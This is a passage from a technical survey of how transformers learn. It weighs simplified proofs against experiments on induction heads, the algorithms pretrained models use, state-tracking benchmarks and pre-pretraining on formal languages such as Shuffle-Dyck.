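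Some proofs relax one of the conditions. For example, those about sparse XOR and about stages allow several heads but let attention depend only on position. The simplifications are still common in new work. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) needs labels only for the first step of the chain, whereas earlier proofs used teacher forcing on several steps. But it still keeps the value matrix fixed and uses the population loss.

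Theorists who accept these simplifications expect the mechanisms they isolate to recur in larger models, and sometimes they can check part of this. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained a fuller version of their one-layer model in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026) and found that the weight blocks their theory omits hardly changed.

The opposing view is that depth, adaptive optimizers, learned embeddings and mixed data change the path of training, so a proof that leaves them out may describe something that never happens in practice. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta's calculations provide evidence for this, since replacing Adam with plain gradient descent changes how training time grows with vocabulary size. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) object to artificial languages, simplified architectures, and training that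 freezes some weights or updates parts of the model in sequence.

Evidence that a result carries over to large language models can be a proof, a tested quantitative prediction, or only a resemblance. Attention sinks and the early collapse of internal vectors in OLMo-2 are resemblances, because the theory does not predict their size or timing in those models.

### One theorem for several tasks

Most of the theorems cover one task each. Zhang and colleagues instead prove a single result for every task of the form

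Y = σ(V\* X S\*) + noise.

Each column of X is a token, V\* transforms the tokens, and S\* specifies, for each position, which K tokens to average. The function σ is either the identity or a simple nonlinearity. This form includes a convolutional layer with average pooling, a graph convolution in which every node has the same number of neighbours, selecting and averaging tokens at fixed positions, and linear prediction from one relevant group of features.

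The student is a one-layer transformer whose attention depends only on position. Its value matrix and its merged key-query matrix start at zero, and gradient descent trains both at once on the population squared loss, with independent Gaussian inputs. Because of the symmetry of these inputs, the value matrix is always a multiple of V\*, and the attention scores take only two values, one for relevant tokens and one for irrelevant ones. The proof therefore has to follow only three numbers instead of all the weights. After T steps with learning rate η on sequences of D tokens, the loss above the noise level lies between two constant multiples of

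K D⁴ / (η T).

The matching lower bound shows that 1/T is the true rate for this model. But training can be extremely slow. The theorem requires η to be at most of order D^(−5/2), so the number of steps grows at least like D^(6.5). Ignoring constants, that is around ten trillion steps for 100 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the student to imitate the first layer of an image classifier on handwritten digits, which are not Gaussian. The cosine similarity between the learned value matrix and the classifier's filters rose above 0.9. Attention matched the pooling groups except at the top and bottom edges of the images, where the patches are mostly blank and give the model nothing to learn from.

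The result is proved for its class of tasks, and the digits are a modest test outside its assumptions. It covers more than one task, but all the tasks share one equation, in which the choice of tokens to average never depends on their content. The class therefore excludes finding a matching bracket, the symbol s or the latest value of a variable.

### Word associations in natural text

Im and colleagues study a simplified transformer but train it on natural text. It can have several layers, with residual connections and relative position encodings, and gradient descent trains all the layers together to predict the next token. The model has no feedforward networks, and it uses one-hot embeddings and one merged attention matrix per layer. Training starts from zero or very small random weights and uses the full data set at each step.

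Near zero, many of the gradients vanish until other weights have moved. One can therefore expand each weight matrix in powers of the learning rate η and keep only the first term that is not zero. After s steps, these leading terms are:

- for the output matrix, sη times a table B of which word follows which;
- for each value matrix, a term of order (sη)² that combines B with a table Φ of which words tend to occur earlier in the same text;
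- for each attention matrix, a term of order (sη)⁴ that combines the same statistics and directs attention to words that help to predict the next one.

The entry of B for words i and j is P(i) · (P(j|i) − 1/|V|), where P(i) is the share of the text that is word i, P(j|i) is the probability that word j follows it, and |V| is the vocabulary size. On a collection of children's stories, B links "red" to "truck", and Φ links "fish" to "pond". Words that follow the same words, such as "happy" and "excited", also become associated.

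The powers of sη give the same order as in the occurrence language, with the output layer first and attention last. All the attention layers start out learning the same thing, so extra depth has no distinct role at this stage.

The proof covers only the beginning of training, which is the first five steps for three layers, sequences of 200 tokens and η = 0.005. The error bound in the main text is also too loose to confirm the formula for attention. The leading term exceeds the bound only if the matrix of word statistics has a norm above about 1,000, but that matrix is built from averaged probabilities and should be far smaller.

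The formulas are much more accurate than the bounds suggest. In a three-layer model trained on the stories with this learning rate, the cosine similarity between predicted and learned weights never fell below 0.998 in 100 epochs. With a learning rate ten times as high, the theorem does not cover even one step, yet the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35, which is equivalent to guessing among about 210 equally likely words, so the model was still in the early stages of learning to predict text.

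Im and colleagues then compared the formulas with Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with 24 layers, many heads and feedforward networks. They could not read word associations directly from its weights, so they compared patterns of correlation between words. Early in training, agreement was strong in all layers, except for attention in the first layer. Agreement then weakened, starting with the earlier layers. The comparison ends at step 512 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps.

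Of the training theories here, this one has the best claim to a tested quantitative prediction about a real language model. Its formulas come from the text alone, with no constants fitted to Pythia. But they describe associations between words and don't predict when a model learns to count, track states or match brackets.

### Induction heads

Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, appear in language models as well as in toy tasks. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured when they form in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. With batches of B sequences of C tokens each, the heads start to form after about

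574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 tokens.

Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986, and adding the model's size did not improve the prediction. With B = 16 and C = 1,024, the formula gives 46 million tokens, or about 2,800 steps.

The training run of Fittschen and colleagues tests the formula on data that Aoyama and colleagues did not use. With B = 8 and C = 2,048, the formula predicts that induction heads form at 39 million tokens. In the randomly initialized model, they formed between about 15 and 30 million words, or roughly 21 to 42 million tokens. The prediction falls within this range, but the formula is empirical, and no theorem about gradient descent yields its exponents of 0.63 and 0.38.

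Aoyama and colleagues also varied the text. When fewer passages contained repeated word pairs, the heads became weaker but did not form noticeably later. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, the heads did not form. These results support the choice of data in toy tasks, which are designed to make repetition useful.

Fittschen and colleagues also tested how the heads affect learning. They trained a "donor" model on 100 million words of English, replaced its tokenizer, embeddings and output layer, and then trained it on new English text. After 30 million words of the new text, its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 70.9, compared with 88.4 for a model that started from random weights.

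Moving the donor's first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a random model gave 79% of this advantage. Using six random heads in place of the chosen ones gave 37%. Resetting the chosen parts in the donor left 6%. Writing the circuit into a random model by hand, without copying any of the donor's weights, gave a perplexity of 70.5. This is strong causal evidence that a mechanism known from toy models speeds up learning on natural text.

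The evidence about how the circuit develops is weaker. In the simplified proof by Bietti and colleagues, the layer that looks one token back learns last. If that layer were also the bottleneck in real models, supplying it should help most. Together with the first layer, the two previous-token heads gave 64% of the donor's advantage, compared with 39% for the four induction heads. This result fits that prediction, but the experiment was not designed to test the proof.

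The position of the heads also depended on chance. When Fittschen and colleagues trained the same random network three times with new embeddings and a new data order, the runs had no induction head in common. There is a resemblance to the regression model of Yüksel and colleagues, where tiny initial differences determine which head moves on to the next pattern.

The previous-token head in the real circuit also relies on a constant vector that the simple models lack, which the first layer's feedforward network adds at every position. When the researchers set that network's output to zero, the head's attention to the previous token fell from 99% to 3%. Toy models often supply position codes that make this vector unnecessary.

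### Algorithms inside pretrained models

In a hidden Markov model, a chain of states that the observer cannot see produces the visible symbols. For example, someone might flip one of two biased coins and occasionally switch between them in secret. To predict the next flip well, the observer has to keep estimating which coin is in use.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 pretrained language models sequences from 75 such processes, without fine-tuning. As the sequences grew longer, the models' predictions usually approached the best possible ones. No known algorithm matched the models in every setting, but three families came close. Two predict from the last n symbols, and the third uses the frequencies of pairs and triples.

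To see which of these a model uses, Dai and colleagues ran Qwen-3-1.7B on one sequence and changed its activations to match what a candidate algorithm would compute on a different sequence. If the model uses that algorithm, its prediction should change accordingly. When the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, changing the bigram statistics encoded in the activations had almost no effect, even though these statistics could be read from them. Changing the encoded prediction based on the last few symbols had a much stronger effect. When the latest symbol nearly revealed the state, bigram statistics were enough to predict the next symbol, and changing them also changed the model's prediction.

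OLMo-2-1B was an exception. The correct estimate of the hidden state could be decoded from its activations, but even replacing the entire activation vector did not steer its predictions, and the model did poorly on the task. It seems to contain the right information without using it, which suggests that decoding information from a model's activations is not enough to infer its algorithm.

A one-layer transformer trained on a single hidden Markov process came much closer to a known rule. It attended only to recent tokens, and its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols.

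These results fit with the experiments on Markov chains, in which transformers passed through estimators that use longer and longer contexts. However, Dai and colleagues studied finished models, so their results are no evidence about the order in which those models learned. They show that the final algorithms are similar, but the tests mostly used small alphabets and included detailed interventions in only a few models.

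### State tracking in current models

Theories of length generalization make clearer predictions about current models. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state-tracking tasks into four nested classes and tests language models on them with sequences of up to 64,000 updates. The aperiodic class corresponds to the star-free languages. The soluble class adds parity and the clock, and the general class also includes shuffled cups.

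| Class | Typical update | Transformers trained on the task | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | Set x to 4, permanently | Learn it, but fail on much longer inputs | Strong |
| Aperiodic | Set x to 4, later to 2 | Learn it, but fail on much longer inputs | Strong |
| Soluble | Add 5 to x | Fail on longer inputs | Fall to chance between about 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |
| General finite | Swap x and y | Do not fully learn it even at training lengths | Fall to chance between about 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |

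The trained transformers had 275 million parameters and were trained on inputs with up to 256 updates. Those with rotary position codes, a common way to encode relative positions, still worked on inputs up to roughly ten times that length, while those without position codes failed on any longer inputs. The frontier models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two smaller pretrained Olmo 3 models, each with 7 billion parameters, reached about 90% on aperiodic tasks but did no better than chance on general ones at any length.

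In theory, transformers should not generalize to longer inputs on soluble and general tasks, and the frontier models fail on exactly those tasks. This result supports the predicted division between the classes, though only qualitatively. All four versions of each problem come from the same source sequence, so they have the same number of variables and updates.

Another explanation, which needs no theory of transformers, is that errors affect the answer more often in some classes than in others. In the first two classes, an error in one update often has no effect on the final answer, because it concerns another variable or a later update overwrites it. When every update adds to x, a single error makes the answer wrong. A model that gets 99.9% of such steps right would have only a 37% chance of making no error in 1,000 steps. On the benchmark, problems in which more updates affect the answer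 are also harder, even within the general class.

Some results do not fit the theory. An idealized transformer can solve r-trivial tasks at every length, but the trained transformers did not. The same sequence was much easier for the pretrained models in one text format than in another, which a theory based on task structure cannot explain. Presenting the least sensitive examples first had almost no effect on most architectures, although a curriculum is central to several proofs about parity.

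Dropping an idealized assumption can even reverse a conclusion. Earlier work had proved that one type of recurrent network cannot tell whether a string of a's has even length. In the benchmark, networks of this type solved the soluble tasks perfectly, even on strings far longer than those in training. The earlier proof assumed exact arithmetic, while *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs a network that succeeds by using rounding. The earlier theorem therefore doesn't rule out the trained networks' success, though the construction doesn't show that they use rounding in the same way.

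### Training on brackets before text

If a transformer learns something general from formal languages, training on them first should help it learn natural language. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) tested this "pre-pretraining" with four formal languages. Shuffle-Dyck, in which every bracket must close but brackets of different types may cross, as in ([)], worked best. It has nesting, and a program that only counts and compares can recognize it, a property drawn from the theory of length generalization.

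In their largest experiment, a model with a billion parameters first trained on about 30 million tokens of brackets. It then needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the same loss that an ordinary model reached with 1.63 billion, a saving of 33%. The loss curve is nearly flat at that point, so the difference in quality was much smaller, about 2% in perplexity according to Stern and colleagues.

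Hu and colleagues also found signs that the model reuses what it learned from the brackets. They identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for the brackets. After training on text, the model did better with only these heads than with only the other half or a random half. Random strings were a poor substitute for the brackets, and strings that imitated only the frequencies of neighbouring brackets also helped less than the brackets did.

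These experiments show that training on a formal language can leave useful structure in the weights. They do not test claims about phases, max-margin directions or convergence rates, and Hu and colleagues do not derive the 33% figure from a theory.

Later tests gave mixed results. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated the experiment in six languages and with several model sizes, and found that gains varied widely, with about 6% in some English runs and about 14% in others. Stern and colleagues found that, at equal compute, pre-pretraining never beat training only on natural text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. When they added the brackets to the usual training without reducing the text, the brackets helped at 50 or 100 million tokens of text but no longer at a billion.

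The comparison can also depend on the starting weights. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) trains a model on grids of symbols that evolve by random rules before ordinary pretraining. Stern and colleagues reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity from this method. They then reduced the initial scale of the embeddings from 1 to 0.02, which improved the ordinary model more than the one with the extra training and closed the gap between them. The starting scale also matters in the theory of saddles, but the theory did not predict this result.

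Yamaguchi and colleagues report more lasting gains. In nine of twelve combinations of model size and training data, Shuffle-Dyck raised the average score on standard benchmarks by at least 0.6 points. In a run of 100 billion tokens, it saved a 3-billion-parameter model at least 21 billion tokens. The gains did not consistently come with better grammar, contrary to what Hu and colleagues' explanation would suggest. They appeared only with tasks that improved retrieval of information from far back in the text.

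These findings conflict less than they seem to. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured benchmark scores, while Stern and colleagues relied mainly on the loss, although they found no consistent advantage on benchmarks either. The controls also differ. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave one control model 500 additional steps on ordinary text to match the extra training, then reset the optimizer. Stern and colleagues found that such a reset made their control worse, so part of the apparent gain in Yamaguchi and colleagues' study may come from a weakened control.

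In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) also trained for about 100 billion tokens, using a model with 254 million parameters. Pre-pretraining on brackets lowered the model's final perplexity by just under 1%. Accuracy on 17 skills rose from 77.3% to 80.3% with pre-pretraining on brackets, and to 87.4% with pre-pretraining on logical derivations. However, Cheng and colleagues kept only skills on which at least one pre-pretrained model had reached 80%, which favours pre-pretraining.

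What transfers also depends on the data. The Shuffle-Dyck donors of Fittschen and colleagues formed no induction heads. They lowered perplexity by 11% after 10 million words of English text, compared with 45% for English donors. But the English donors' advantage faded once the ordinary model had formed its own induction heads, and by 300 million words Shuffle-Dyck was slightly ahead. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that the useful weights were mainly in the feedforward networks for natural language and in the attention layers for code. A theory of attention alone would therefore leave out much of the effect.

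*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the weights help for reasons beyond their convenient scale. Small models first trained to track the contents of a stack later did better on questions that require several dependent steps, by up to 3.9 points on one benchmark, although their perplexity was no lower. Replacing the stack with a queue removed the benefit. In a simpler test without any text training, shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix, which leaves their sizes unchanged, made the model learn much less well.

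The stack task helped most when it came before the text, much less when it was mixed in, and not at all when it came after. Stern and colleagues found that models gradually forget their synthetic tasks once training on text begins. Mixing the tasks in throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve the loss on text. A model can therefore lose the skill it was first trained on and still benefit from having learned it, at least on some tasks. Shinnick and colleagues saw the benefit persist through billions of tokens of text, but no current theorem explains why.
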